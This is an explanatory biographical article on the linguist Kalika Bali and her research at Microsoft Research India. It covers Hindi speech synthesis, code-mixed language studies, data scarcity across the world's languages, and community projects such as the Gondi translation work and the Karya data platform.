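# Kalika Bali: linguist and researcher at Microsoft Research India

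## How did Kalika Bali move from linguistics to speech technology and Microsoft?

Kalika Bali is an Indian linguist who works on language technology at Microsoft Research India, the company's lab in Bengaluru. She has spent more than two decades in natural language processing (NLP), which builds computer systems to handle human language. She has worked mostly on the languages of India and on low-resource languages, which have too little digital text, recorded speech or labelled data for engineers to build technology by the usual methods. A low-resource language can still have many speakers. Bali pointed out on the Microsoft Research podcast *Ideas* that Gondi, a language of central India, has around three million speakers, more than Welsh.

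Bali is now a Senior Principal Researcher. That title appears in the text of her Microsoft profile, *Kalika Bali*, and in RegHorizon's conference biography, *Kalika Bali*, although the heading of the Microsoft profile still reads "Principal Researcher". According to the profile, she works on multilingual and multicultural AI, gender bias in technology, and making large language models (LLMs) useful in more languages. LLMs, the systems behind current chatbots, learn to continue and produce text from very large amounts of it. People outside the field are most likely to know her from a TED talk or from TIME magazine's first list of influential people in AI.

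### Chemistry, linguistics, Fiji

Bali's first degree was in chemistry. She described how she then came to linguistics in Stanford's *Podcast episode* (2022), an interview with the linguist Chris Potts and his co-host Aasavari Kakne. She had liked electrons and the uncertainty principle but found the teaching dry, and she went into journalism very briefly. Then she visited a university in Delhi to pick up application forms for someone else, liked the place, and took a prospectus for herself. Two master's subjects appealed to her: ancient history and linguistics, which she knew nothing about. Both entrance exams were on the same day in May, in a building with no electricity or fans. She put the temperature at 47 or 49 degrees Celsius. She took the linguistics exam in the morning and skipped the history exam in the afternoon because she could not stand the heat any longer.

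Bali says she chose her subject almost by accident, but her interest in talking machines was older. In her early teens, when there was hardly a computer around her, she watched *2001: A Space Odyssey* and was struck by HAL, the ship's computer that holds conversations with the crew.

When Microsoft Research asked Bali who had influenced her, she named two academics. Anvita Abbi, her professor in India, received the Padma Shri, a national honour, for her work on endangered languages. Bali credits Abbi with giving her a sense of what languages are and why it matters to save them. Ken Stevens, a speech scientist at MIT, studied how people produce speech, and Bali first saw the mathematics behind it through his ideas.

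Her knowledge of speech sounds got her a job in industry. After Delhi she went to York for doctoral studies, then left to teach linguistics, including the acoustics of speech sounds, at the University of the South Pacific in Fiji. It is unclear from her wording ("where I'd gone for my Ph.D. Studies") whether she finished the doctorate, and the biography on her Microsoft profile lists no degrees. While she was in Fiji, a Belgian speech company that wanted to start work on Indian languages contacted her. She does not name the company in her account, but she says it wanted a phonetician, a specialist in speech sounds, because at that time nobody could build speech technology for a language without people who knew how the language sounded.

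While working in Belgium and then London, Bali saw speech products for English, French and German making life easier for people who already had plenty of ways to use a computer. She turned towards Indian languages because she thought the same technology would matter more in India, where many people who could not read well enough to use a computer could still talk to one. She also found that she wanted to build things rather than only publish research on phonetics.

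Bali then worked for several start-ups and larger companies, including Hewlett-Packard in India, before joining Microsoft. She gives no years for the early moves. In an episode that Metacast's *Ideas* (2024) dates to April 11, 2024, she told Microsoft Research that she had joined "almost 18 years ago", so she must have arrived in about 2006. The earliest firm dates in her industry career come from two papers from 2004.

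### Getting a computer to read Hindi aloud

Both papers concern text-to-speech, software that turns written text into spoken audio. The better known is *Tools for the development of a Hindi speech synthesis system*, which Bali wrote with Talukdar, Sridhar Krishna Nemala and A. G. Ramakrishnan and which the four presented at a speech synthesis workshop in Pittsburgh in June 2004. It describes a Hindi front end for Festival, a freely available speech synthesis system. The front end works out which sounds the letters stand for.

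A speech synthesiser of that period worked in two stages. *A Rule Based Schwa Deletion Algorithm for Hindi*, by Choudhury and Basu, describes the second, in which the program takes a string of sounds, fetches a short stored recording of each one, joins the recordings, and adjusts the result for intonation. Intonation mostly affects how natural the voice seems, but if the string of sounds is wrong, the listener may not understand the word.

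Hindi's script, Devanagari, is far more regular than English spelling, but converting its letters to sounds is still tricky because one vowel is unwritten. Every consonant letter carries a built-in short vowel, a schwa (roughly the "a" in "about"), unless the writer adds a sign for another vowel. Speakers pronounce some of these schwas and drop others, and the spelling does not show which.

The name of the Taj Mahal is a good test. In Devanagari it has five consonant letters, and only the first carries a written vowel, the long "aa". A program that reads every letter at face value gets *taa-ja-ma-ha-la*, which has too many syllables. It can then apply two rules:

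1. Drop a schwa at the end of a word. This is the reliable rule, and it gives *taajamahal*.
2. Drop a schwa inside the word if a vowel and one consonant come before it, and one consonant and a vowel come after it.

Two schwas now meet the second condition, the one after *j* and the one after *m*. They cannot both be dropped, since that would leave *taajmhal*, with three consonants in a row. Rule sets for Hindi usually work backwards from the end of the word, so the program reaches the schwa after *m* first and drops it. The schwa after *j* now has two consonants after it, so it no longer meets the condition and stays. The program therefore produces the incorrect form *taajamhal*.

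The rule fails because the name is a compound, *taaj* plus *mahal*, and speakers treat each half as a separate word. The rule works if the name is split first. *Taaja* loses its final schwa and becomes *taaj*. *Mahala* also loses its final schwa and becomes *mahal*, but it keeps the schwa after *m* because no vowel comes before it. Together they make *taajmahal*. But the program has to detect whether a word is a compound and where it divides, and Hindi spelling may not mark the boundary.

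Bali and colleagues addressed this difficulty with a front end that deleted schwas by rule. Because the rules failed on compounds, they added an algorithm to detect them. A companion paper, *Automatic Generation of Compound Word Lexicon for Hindi Speech Synthesis* (Deepa, Bali and colleagues, 2004), covered producing a list of compounds automatically rather than by hand. Neither author list shows who did what, so the credit goes to the teams as a whole.

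Choudhury and Basu illustrate why the schwa matters with the Hindi words for "heartbeats" and "to beat", which listeners tell apart largely by which schwa the speaker has dropped. (Monojit Choudhury, then at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur, later became one of Bali's closest collaborators at Microsoft.) Murthy (2017), in *IL Speech Synthesis*, was still using the Taj Mahal as an example of the problem thirteen years later, in a presentation on a system for thirteen Indian languages. The system combined one common set of rules with a list of exceptions for each language.

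### From rules to data

Writing rules of this kind takes very little data. *Letter to Sound Rules*, which describes another Hindi synthesiser, derived its rules from a few hundred words and warned that the set might be incomplete. But the work requires someone who knows the language well enough to write the rules and notice when they fail. Bali had that knowledge, which is why a company in Belgium sought her out in Fiji.

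She entered the field just as this was changing. When she started, she told Microsoft Research, everything was rule-based, and then statistical methods arrived. In speech these were hidden Markov models, which treat an utterance as a chain of unseen states and estimate from recordings how likely each state is to produce a given sound. Engineers no longer had to write down every regularity by hand, but they needed "a lot of data", which somebody had to collect in a set way and then label. Each purpose could need its own labels, so a team might spend years marking parts of speech, and then sentiment, before it could build anything.

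Much of that work had already been done for English. Bali recalls discussing Indian languages with people at large technology companies who had always built on collections others had made years before and could not imagine starting from nothing. A language without such collections was worse off with statistical methods than with rules, which one good linguist could at least start writing.

LLMs changed the data requirements again. They need far more text than the statistical systems did, but most of it needs no labels, and a team can adapt an existing model with a fairly small dataset. This excited Bali most in 2024, because it cuts out years of tagging.

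Bali had raised concerns about these models in remarks to Stanford two years earlier. Their training text comes mostly from the internet, where English dominates, so languages with little presence online start at a disadvantage. Some multilingual models claimed to cover more than a hundred languages, but she thought test data existed for perhaps the top fifty. For the rest, nobody could tell how badly a model performed until people tried to use it. She also thought small communities had become less able to build their own tools. A community in Finland or the Russian Arctic could once make a translation system with open-source tools, some data and a little help. Such communities can't train large models, so they now have to wait for a company or big university to take an interest, or use older tools that may no longer have maintainers.

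The two views are compatible, but a team can make the saving she describes in 2024 only after someone else has paid for the large model and trained it on enough of the language, or of a usefully related one, for a small dataset to be enough. The rule-based approach did not depend on such a model.

### Microsoft and the case for Hindi

In about 2006, Bali joined Microsoft Research India, which aims to have an impact on the company, science and society. She has done much of her research there with Choudhury and with Sunayana Sitaram. Her need for language data led her to work on Karya, a project that began in the lab and pays people for small digital tasks.

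Hindi seems to serve all three aims, since it is the biggest language in India and little technology existed for it. But Bali remembers "very solid pushback" when she said that she wanted to work on it. People asked why she did not work on German instead. She answered that plenty of researchers were already working on German and would solve its problems, while nobody was looking at Hindi. Gretchen Huizinga, the host of the Microsoft podcast, added that colleagues had warned Bali that working on the most marginalised languages would only marginalise her, and Bali confirmed this.

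Bali does not say who made the German remark to her or where she was working at the time, so it would be unfair to attribute it to Microsoft. She does say that no one thought Hindi was economically viable fifteen years before the interview, which suggests about 2009, when she had been at the lab for about three years.

Bali says that journals and conferences were also part of the problem, because no one would publish a paper that dealt only with Indian or low-resource languages. That can't be literally true, since her own two papers from 2004 are only about Hindi. But one appeared at a specialist workshop on speech synthesis and the other at a conference on language resources, where a single-language paper had the best chance, so her complaint makes more sense as one about the rest of the field. She thinks the rest of the field has improved a good deal. Conferences now have tracks and workshops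 for multilingual and low-resource work, though she still meets a little of the old resistance when the language is a very small one.

She objects most to the idea that this work is charity. Some people think of technology for such communities as a "feel-good" thing, she says, but she considers it necessary and economically sound because some of these languages have millions of speakers. She is in effect claiming both the first and third of the lab's aims. Her economic claim is a forecast about markets, though, and in the interview she supports it with numbers of speakers, not figures on revenue or cost.

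Bali calls herself a linguist by training and a technologist by profession. She told Stanford that this has made her "theory agnostic": she uses whatever linguistics helps with the system she is building, whichever school it comes from. Her training still influences whom she likes to work with. Many of the young researchers who spend a year or two at the lab before a doctorate come from computer science and know little about how language works, because Indian universities keep the two subjects well apart. She jokes that everybody now knows machine learning from birth. She looks for what she calls language intuition, which a person can have without a linguistics degree.

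### The TED talk and the TIME list

Bali gave her best-known talk at TEDxMICA, a TED-style event that students organise at MICA, a marketing and communication school in Ahmedabad. The school's archive lists the talk under its original title, *Can language technology help language communities?* (Bali, 2020), and dates it April 29, 2020. That is more likely the date of the upload than of the event, because India was under a national lockdown that day and Bali remembers walking onto a stage. TED released the talk on April 12, 2021, as "The giant leaps in language technology — and who's left behind". According to *For the First Time Ever, TEDxMICA Talk Released as TED Talk* (MBA Rendezvous), it was the first TEDxMICA talk in seven years that TED had picked up.

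The talk begins with the fact that speech technology supports just over a hundred languages, while more than 5,000 have no resources from which to build any. In her summary for Stanford, Bali said she had argued that language technology can change people's lives, that communities want different things from it, and that the most useful solution is sometimes not the most advanced one. TED made her document every claim with a reference and show consent for every photograph. She was less prepared for the response. So many people wrote asking for help with their own languages that within about a month she could no longer reply to them all. She also got hate mail, some of it from people demanding to know why a Microsoft researcher was talking about low-resource languages.

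On September 7, 2023, TIME published its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI, which Jacobs (2023) introduced in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*. Microsoft Research's *News & features* page named four people on the list who were connected with the company: Kevin Scott, Jaime Teevan, Kate Crawford and Bali. According to her own profile, TIME chose Bali for her efforts to break down language barriers and make AI more inclusive. Gulf News, in *Time magazine's 1st-ever top 100 AI list honours many Indian talents*, also attributed her selection to years of work on language barriers in technology.

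## What did her research show about mixed languages and languages left without technology?

Bali did most of this research with Monojit Choudhury, and some of it with Sunayana Sitaram. Choudhury, who had moved to Microsoft Research India by 2014, co-wrote all the studies of mixed language below and the 2020 survey of the world's languages. He had left by April 2024, when Bali called him "my ex-colleague" in an interview with Microsoft Research. Sitaram worked with them both in 2018 on a method for generating mixed-language text. She is still at the lab, and in 2026 her team published an audit of the tests developers use for multilingual AI.

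### Two languages in one sentence

Code-mixing means using two languages within a sentence, and code-switching means changing language between sentences, though researchers often use the terms interchangeably. Bali told Microsoft Research that by some estimates half the world talks this way. She said that people like her dream in this mixture and speak it with their siblings. Computers have to handle it to understand people's most natural speech.

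Engineers used to build systems for one language at a time, and Bali says that having an English engine and a Hindi engine does not solve the problem of handling sentences that mix the two. One such sentence is *Iss jung mein hamare bachne ki* chance low *hai*, "our chance of survival in this war is low". A program that splits it by language gives the English engine "chance low", which no English speaker would say in that order, and gives the Hindi engine a sentence with those two words missing.

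The program also has to identify which words are English. This is hard because Indians often type Hindi in Roman letters, with no fixed spelling. Some words can't be split between the engines. Bali's example for Stanford was "chaloing", which joins the Hindi *chalo*, "walk", to the English "-ing". She said in 2022 that such words were still difficult, and that identifying languages was even harder in speech.

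In *POS Tagging of English-Hindi Code-Mixed Social Media Content* (2014), Vyas, Gella, Bali, Choudhury and a fifth researcher measured how badly the two-engine approach fails. They collected 6,983 Facebook posts and comments from the public pages of BBC Hindi, the film stars Amitabh Bachchan and Shahrukh Khan, and the politician Narendra Modi. About 93% were in Roman script. In the part that a linguist labelled by hand, 17% of the posts and comments mixed or switched languages, and these contained a quarter of the words.

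The task was to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, which was a basic first step in language software at the time. The program predicted the language of each word, converted the Hindi words to Devanagari, and sent each stretch of Hindi or English to a tagger for that language. The team tested it on 381 posts and comments (4,135 words), first with the correct answers to the earlier steps supplied and then without them.

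| What the team gave the program | Hindi words tagged correctly | English words tagged correctly | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's language and its Devanagari spelling | 75.1% | 82.7% | 79.0% |
| Each word's language only | 65.6% | 81.7% | 74.9% |
| Neither | 44.7% | 80.7% | 65.4% |

Accuracy fell by 30 points on Hindi but barely changed on English. The program identified the language of 84.6% of words correctly, but it labeled a third of the Hindi words as English. Its English training examples came from text messages and were full of abbreviations, while its Hindi examples had none, so it labeled *h*, short for *hai* ("is"), as English.

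### Where a speaker can switch

A system that handled both languages together would need mixed text to learn from, and there was very little of it, so the team generated some. They could do this because bilinguals don't mix languages at random, and linguists have proposed theories about where they switch. Bhat, Choudhury and Bali (2016), in *Grammatical Constraints on Intra-sentential Code-Switching*, turned two of these theories into programs. One was the equivalence constraint, proposed by the linguist Shana Poplack in 1980, which holds that people switch only at points where the grammars of both languages are satisfied.

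Their example starts from a sentence and its translation:

- English: Saturday is boring from that perspective.
- Hindi: *Shanivar neeras hai uss nazariye se* (word for word, "Saturday boring is that perspective from").

The word order differs in two places. Hindi puts "is" after "boring", and it puts "from" after the phrase it belongs to. Now try three mixtures:

1. *Shanivar neeras hai* from that perspective. The rule allows this. By the time of the switch the speaker has said "Saturday", "boring" and "is". An English speaker would have said the same three words by then, in a different order, so English can simply finish the sentence.
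2. *Shanivar neeras hai* that perspective *se*. The rule forbids this. English needs "from" before "that perspective", and here the Hindi word for "from" comes after it.
3. *Shanivar neeras hai* that *nazariye se*. The rule allows this, because both languages put "that" before the noun.

The other theory leads to the opposite judgment on the second and third sentences. In this theory, one language supplies the frame of the sentence and the other fills slots in it. A whole phrase such as "that perspective" can go into a Hindi frame, but a small grammatical word such as "that" can't go in alone.

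Five young Hindi-English bilinguals then rated some of the generated sentences from 0 to 5 for how likely they were to hear or use them. A version of the first mixture, with "point of view" for "perspective", averaged only 2.4, although both theories allow the pattern. "Saturday is boring *uss nazariye se*" averaged 3.6, but one judge gave it 1 and another gave it 5. "Will *tum* come tomorrow?", with the Hindi for "you", averaged 1.8. Some judges said that *neeras* was too formal to use in a mixed sentence, which neither theory takes into account. Bhat and colleagues concluded that both theories allow bad sentences and rule out good ones. This was only a pilot with five judges, but they disagreed noticeably. Choudhury has continued to work on the question, and *Code-Mixed Text Analysis & Generation*, a web page from the Indian research group Precog, lists a 2024 paper he co-wrote on which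 mixed sentences people accept.

### Does generated text help?

An imperfect rule can still produce useful training data. Pratapa, Bhat, Choudhury, Sitaram, Bali and colleagues tested this in *Language Modeling for Code-Mixing* (2018). They guessed that a mixed-language system might need ten or even a hundred times as much data as a single-language one. Mixed text consists mostly of stretches in one language, so it contains few examples of the switches a model has to learn.

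They used English and Spanish, because collections of mixed tweets already existed for that pair. The procedure had four steps:

1. Translate single-language tweets by machine, and keep a translation only if translating it back gives something close to the original.
2. Match each word with its counterpart in the translation.
3. Work out the grammatical structure of the English sentence and carry it over to the Spanish one.
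4. Generate every mixture that the equivalence constraint allows, while also permitting swaps of single words.

Bali and her colleagues generated 31 million mixed-language sentences from 100,000 sentence pairs. They trained on a small sample of these, and got the best results when the sampled sentences switched languages about as often as real tweets do.

The team measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower scores are better. A model trained on single-language tweets and 5,000 real mixed tweets scored 1,041 on the newer of two test sets. Adding generated sentences lowered that to 986, and lowered the score on the older set from 861 to 772. Doubling the real mixed tweets to 10,000, with no generated text, gave 991 on the newer set, so the generated sentences helped about as much as another 5,000 real tweets. The grammar of the generated sentences also mattered,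 since splicing pieces of tweets together at random gave 1,060, worse than adding no artificial text.

These gains are modest. With 50,000 real mixed tweets, adding generated text made almost no difference (812 without it, 808 with it). On the newer test set, the model with the best overall score did slightly worse than the baseline at the switch points, so its improvement came from the words in between. The experiment supports the method for language pairs with little mixed data, but it does not give a figure for Hindi and English, whose word orders differ more than those of Spanish and English.

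### Do people want a chatbot that mixes?

Even if a chatbot understands mixed language, it might annoy people by mixing languages itself. In *User Perception of Code-Switching Dialog Systems*, Bawa, Choudhury and Bali (2018) found three groups of users with different attitudes to such chatbots. For a later, larger experiment, reported in *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?*, Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues (2020) recruited 91 people in India who were all proficient in English and whose Hindi ranged from basic to native.

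No program at the time could mix languages on demand, so the team had a trained linguist do it, hidden from the users. The linguist translated each message into English, passed it to Mitsuku, an existing English chatbot, and rewrote the reply with as much Hindi as the experiment required. Every participant first talked to an English-only version. Then 46 people got a bot that mixed Hindi and English in every reply, and 45 got one that "nudged". The nudging bot began in English and added a little Hindi, then continued and later added more if the user also mixed, or backed off if the user didn't.

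On a seven-point scale, users gave the language-mixing bots 5.28 for conversation, compared with 4.46 for the English bot, and 5.24 for seeming human, compared with 4.39. Just over half said the mixing had improved their opinion of the bot, 13% said it had harmed it, and the rest said it had made no difference. People who liked the mixing found the bot friendlier or said it talked the way they did with friends and family. Some users complained that it was too informal, awkward or overdone.

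Bawa and colleagues attribute the split mainly to fluency and attitudes to mixing. The evidence on fluency is weaker than it first appears, because average ratings were similar at every level of Hindi, although native speakers agreed with one another more. The 64 people who mixed languages themselves found the bots more human than the other participants did. Those 64 gave the bot that always mixed 5.5 for seeming human and the nudging bot 5.38, though they disagreed slightly less about the nudging bot.

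The team advised designers to nudge when they don't know the user, since constant mixing pleases enthusiasts and puts off others. That is sensible, but the two scores are too close to show which approach is better. The comparison with English is also weaker because everyone used the English bot first, so novelty may account for some of the preference. The team chose that order because a bot that suddenly speaks Hindi would change what people expected of the next one.

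Large language models have since made mixed language easier to handle. In 2022 Bali told Stanford that a model trained on plenty of both languages, and then on a little mixed text, seemed to work fairly well. Two years later she told Microsoft Research that code-mixing "might be an easier problem to solve right now", because generative models can draw on so many languages. Both remarks depend on the model having enough training data in each language.

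### Counting what each language has

Most languages lack the data needed to build language technology, as Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) set out to show in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. Bali and Choudhury were the last two of its five authors. The paper opens by comparing two national languages, Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, and Somali, with 18 million. Dutch had two million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in two large catalogues of language data, while Somali had 5,500 articles and two entries.

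The paper uses the LDC and ELRA catalogues to estimate how much labelled data each language has, meaning data in which people have marked the right answers, and Wikipedia to estimate how much unlabelled text it has. The team plotted these two measures against each other and sorted 2,485 languages into six classes.

| Class | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
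| 0, Left-Behinds | Almost none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Warlpiri, Dahalo |
| 1, Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2, Hopefuls | A small amount of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Konkani, Irish |
| 3, Rising Stars | Plenty of text, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Bengali, Indonesian |
| 4, Underdogs | Plenty of text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
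| 5, Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

The difference between labelled and unlabelled data mattered in 2020 because models had begun to learn from unlabelled text in many languages and to apply labelled examples from a few of them to the others. This new technique could help languages in class 3, but not those in class 0, which had no text to learn from. Joshi and colleagues thought that lifting class 0 languages into the digital world was "probably impossible".

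They also looked at which languages researchers wrote about in ten conferences and journals and in the field's workshops. For each venue, they ranked languages by how many papers mentioned them, then took a kind of average rank for each class. At ACL, the field's leading conference, that was 3 for the Winners, 157 for the Hopefuls and 725 for the Left-Behinds. They found that workshops and LREC, a conference on language resources, were the most inclusive. Bali's two papers from 2004 had appeared at venues of these kinds. For the Left-Behinds, though, LREC's figure was 811, worse than ACL's.

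Several conferences covered a wider range of languages in the 2010s. The method may overstate this change because it counts mentions, so a paper that tests one model on a hundred languages counts for all of them.

Joshi and colleagues feared that special conference tracks for low-resource languages would marginalise those languages further. They wanted every author and reviewer to answer questions about whether a method works across languages. Bali seemed more positive about special tracks in 2024, when she cited them as progress.

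### What the classes leave out

The classification is easy to use because it measures so few things. It counts each dataset as one, regardless of size, and leaves out data outside the two catalogues. It also covers only 2,485 of the world's 7,000 or more languages, so the share with almost no data is probably higher than the paper's 88%. A language's class doesn't indicate whether the technology works or why the data is missing.

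Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) addressed the last of these in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*. They studied 6,003 languages and included social, economic and infrastructural conditions, which earlier studies had mostly left out. Using data from Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, they found that the number of speakers explains only about 30% of the variation in how many models a language has. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Official status seems to matter a great deal. The number of models per language falls more steeply after the 116th-ranked language, Maithili, which is spoken in India and Nepal. Nearly all the languages ranked above it are official languages of a state or an international body.

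The gap is also growing. English has gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom have gained about four each. Occhini and colleagues acknowledge that a model's presence on the site shows only that somebody made an effort, and the model may not work well.

Sitaram's team examined whether developers test their models across languages. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. Its title and six classes are borrowed from the 2020 paper, but Bali is not an author of the 2026 one. The benchmarks contained 242 datasets and covered 219 languages.

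Languages in classes 0 and 1, those with the fewest resources, make up 65% of the languages tested, but their tests cover few kinds of task. The 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 usually have tests for one to three of the audit's 15 kinds of task, most often translation or sorting text by sentiment or topic. The ten languages that the audit puts in the top class typically have tests for 14.

Many of the tests were also written in English and then translated, so they don't really reflect the language they test. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each language in each dataset separately and found that 56% of cases were translations from English. Only 35% of the datasets are translations, but a translated dataset tends to cover many languages. Translated questions can sound stilted, and they cover topics that mattered to the people who wrote the English versions. The datasets best grounded in local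 culture cover the fewest languages. They include Samiksha, a health benchmark that Bali and Sitaram helped to build with Indian communities.

Another problem with some older tests is that models may have been trained on the questions. To check for this, the team compared models' performance on the original wording and on paraphrases. For PAWS-X, an older translated test, 68% of model-language pairs showed signs of earlier exposure, while MILU, a newer test for Indian languages, showed none. The method is less reliable in low-resource languages because the model that writes the paraphrases is weaker in them.

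The gap is largest for safety. Across all 242 datasets, the audit found only about 25 cases of a language with a safety test, nearly all in the higher classes, so speakers of a low-resource language have practically no evidence that a chatbot is safe to use in it. Developers are not filling the gap either, since only four of the 23 recent model releases that the team checked reported safety tests in more than one language.

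## How does she build technology and collect data with language communities?

Bali and Choudhury call their way of working with communities 4D, for discover, design, develop and deploy. They adapted it from design thinking, which starts from what users need. Bali told Microsoft Research that a team should first talk to people and watch what they do, because researchers arrive with their own ideas of what is useful. The team should then design with the people who will use the result. She gives the example of an app that verifies new users by phone number. Many Indian women have no number of their own, and others may not feel safe giving one out. Developing and deploying happen together, as the team releases something quickly, lets it fail and tries again.

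Discovery also requires a way to choose among the technologies a team could build. In *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good*, Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali (2021) complained that researchers mostly relied on their own expertise or ad hoc surveys. Critics wanted communities to have a say but had not offered a principled way to give them one. The paper uses methods from fields such as economics and psychology to rank possible technologies by users' preferences.

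### Gondi

India's 2011 census counted about 11.3 million Gonds, but only about 2.7 million Gondi speakers. They live in six states, and speakers of some dialects can't understand each other. Bali, Choudhury, Sitaram and others chose Gondi for *Unsung Challenges of Building and Deploying Language Technologies* (2019), hoping to work out a procedure that other projects could follow.

Mehta, Diddee and colleagues (2022) report the results in *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language*, which lists Bali last of eleven authors. Their main partner was CGNet Swara, a citizen journalism platform. From 2014 it held seven workshops to collect the words Gonds use in different states, and found as many as eight words for water. At an eighth workshop, in 2018, more than 80 people turned the collection into a standard dictionary of 3,500 words, which is now an Android app.

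The community members whom the organisers consulted overwhelmingly wanted one common language, but most were educated and bilingual, and so needed the app least. CGNet Swara had hoped that a teacher who spoke no Gondi could use it to talk to a child who spoke only Gondi. Such a child may know only the local word for water, and the dictionary may have a different one. Mehta and colleagues concluded that "everyone's language" had become "nobody's language", and that a thesaurus might have worked better.

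Translation went better. In 2018 the team, CGNet Swara and the non-profit publisher Pratham Books brought together 20 Gonds, who translated 230 children's books from Hindi in ten days. They worked in small groups, in which people who spoke only Gondi found the right words and bilingual speakers explained the Hindi. They received food, travel and lodging but no pay. Printed copies went to primary schools in the state of Chhattisgarh. (Bali said in 2024 that there was "no book available for Gondi", which overlooks these.)

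Many participants wanted to continue from home, so the team built Adivasi Radio, an Android app that shows users a Hindi word or sentence to translate into Gondi. Adivasi is a general name for India's indigenous peoples. Some users had weak connections, so the team let them download sentences in bulk and work offline. Translators asked for a skip button so they wouldn't have to guess, but then used it to skip long sentences.

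Other people had no room on their phones for the app, so the team also collected translations over WhatsApp. In February 2021 it tried paying translators by the sentence. Some of the most devoted translators had been spending over ten minutes on a single sentence and asking their neighbours for the right word. When they saw others earn more for careless work, they withdrew. The team threw out nearly 12,000 sentences, went back to volunteers, and advised others to pay translators a fixed salary.

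Three Gondi speakers then rated samples from each source out of 100.

| Source | People | Sentences collected | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's book workshop, 2018 | 20 | about 8,000 | 65.4 |
| Adivasi Radio, March to June 2020 | 164 | 17,756 | 58.6 |
| WhatsApp, May to September 2021 | 55 | 37,173 | 36.5 |

With only 60 ratings for each source, the difference between the workshop and the app may not mean much, but WhatsApp was clearly worse. The totals also make the two remote methods look more successful than they were. The team could use only 10,105 of the sentences from Adivasi Radio and just under 12,000 of those from WhatsApp, where many people had typed in Roman letters. For both methods, six people, mostly CGNet Swara staff, did a large share of the work.

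### A Hindi voice for Gondi

The team also wanted Adivasi Radio to offer content in Gondi. They loaded the children's stories, a Gondi news bulletin and CGNet Swara's reports, and added a synthetic voice to read the text aloud for people who spoke only Gondi. No Gondi text-to-speech system existed, so, as Bali told Stanford, they fine-tuned a Hindi one, training the existing model a little further for Gondi. Gondi is a Dravidian language and Hindi is Indo-Aryan, but the Gondi text was in Devanagari, so the Hindi system already had a sound for each letter.

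Bali says it worked, though Mehta and colleagues mention the voice only in passing. Few people used the Gondi material. Most of the app's users were bilingual and could find far more online in Hindi.

The team also trained a model to translate Hindi into Gondi and shrank it from 2.28 gigabytes to 400 megabytes so that it could run on a cheap phone without internet access. Its translations averaged 63 out of 100, close to the workshop's. But the team had not controlled which dialects went into the data, so the model mixed at least three dialects and did not fully suit any of them. It did better as an assistant to translators, who accepted about two-thirds of the words it suggested.

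Mehta and colleagues admit that by 2022 none of these tools had reached wide or lasting use. They judge their work against the criticisms of the linguist Steven Bird, who asks where the tools are that communities actually use and argues that treating indigenous languages as data alienates their speakers. They respond that each project also gave the community something it could use immediately. That is fair for the children's books, but much less so for the dictionary. In a feature on the same work, Microsoft gives a more generous account, saying that the data led to a machine translation "service".

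### Idu Mishmi

The Idu Mishmi, in Arunachal Pradesh in the far north-east, approached Bali's team. Bali puts the number of speakers at under 15,000, while Microsoft's feature gives a figure of under 12,000. Most also speak English or Hindi well and have smartphones. Bali told Stanford that when people offer them technology that will change their lives, they answer that they don't want their lives changed, but want other people to know that they and their language exist.

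The researchers had machine translation and speech recognition in mind, but the community wanted a dictionary they could use on their phones. The state government had just allowed primary schools to teach in Idu Mishmi, and teachers had no written material. A speech system would not have helped with that, or with the disagreement among speakers over how to write the language. Some favoured a script that scholars had based on the phonetic alphabet, and others did not.

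In Microsoft's feature, the team is still creating a framework for the dictionary, which schools would then use. Bali told the story again in 2024 to show why discovery matters, but she did not say whether the team had finished the app.

Bali openly acknowledges that a dictionary app is "zero research" to an NLP researcher, which makes such work professionally difficult. She responds that without a dictionary app there is nothing to build on.

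Diddee, Choudhury, Mukhija and Bali wrote about such dilemmas in *The Six Conundrums of Building and Deploying Language Technologies for Social Good*. The paper is on the programme of ACM COMPASS (2022), a conference on computing and society where most people study how humans use computers. Bali recalls that the reviewers accepted it, but almost all of them found the points fairly obvious and asked whether people in NLP really did not think about them. She thought the question was revealing about NLP, which in her view has come to treat language as data unconnected to people.

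### Karya

The team needed recordings as well as translations for Mundari, the language of a community of about a million people in eastern India. Meenakshi Munda, an anthropologist from the community, and a male speaker read sentences into an app called Karya to provide data for a text-to-speech system.

Karya began with Vivek Seshadri, Bali's colleague at the lab. He wanted people in villages, who mostly did physical labour for very low pay, to earn some extra income from digital tasks such as transcribing audio and digitising documents. He told Microsoft that India was producing more and more of these tasks. Bali needed data for many languages and suggested collecting it through Karya. Language data became the platform's most popular source of income.

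Karya works with more than 200 non-profits, according to The Hans India's *AI begins creating jobs in rural India while building high-quality datasets*. It tests how well recruits can use a phone or computer and gives them harder tasks as they gain experience, according to *Safiya Husain*, the Mulago Foundation's profile of one of Karya's leaders. In a typical language task, the worker reads aloud a sentence shown in the app, which uploads the recording with its text, and software then checks the data. Microsoft's *Village by village, creating the building blocks for AI tools* opens with Baby Rajaram Bokale, a widow in Maharashtra, reading a story in Marathi into her phone at 10:30 p.m. after a day's work. Workers can also learn from what they read, as in a project near Pune that collected Marathi speech during a two-week course on managing money, according to Karya.

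Microsoft spun Karya off in 2021 and has remained a major client. Bali calls it a social enterprise, TIME describes it as a nonprofit, and the Mulago Foundation lists it as for-profit. Microsoft said in 2024 that Karya passes most of its profits to its workers, which may explain why these descriptions differ.

### What do the workers earn?

Bali told Stanford in 2022 that each Indian state sets its own minimum wage, and that Karya's formula for pricing each task used that wage as the floor. In 2024 she said workers got "a little over" the minimum. But Microsoft, in its summary of her video *Karya is creating ethical AI datasets and lifting rural Indians from poverty*, puts the pay at 20 times the minimum.

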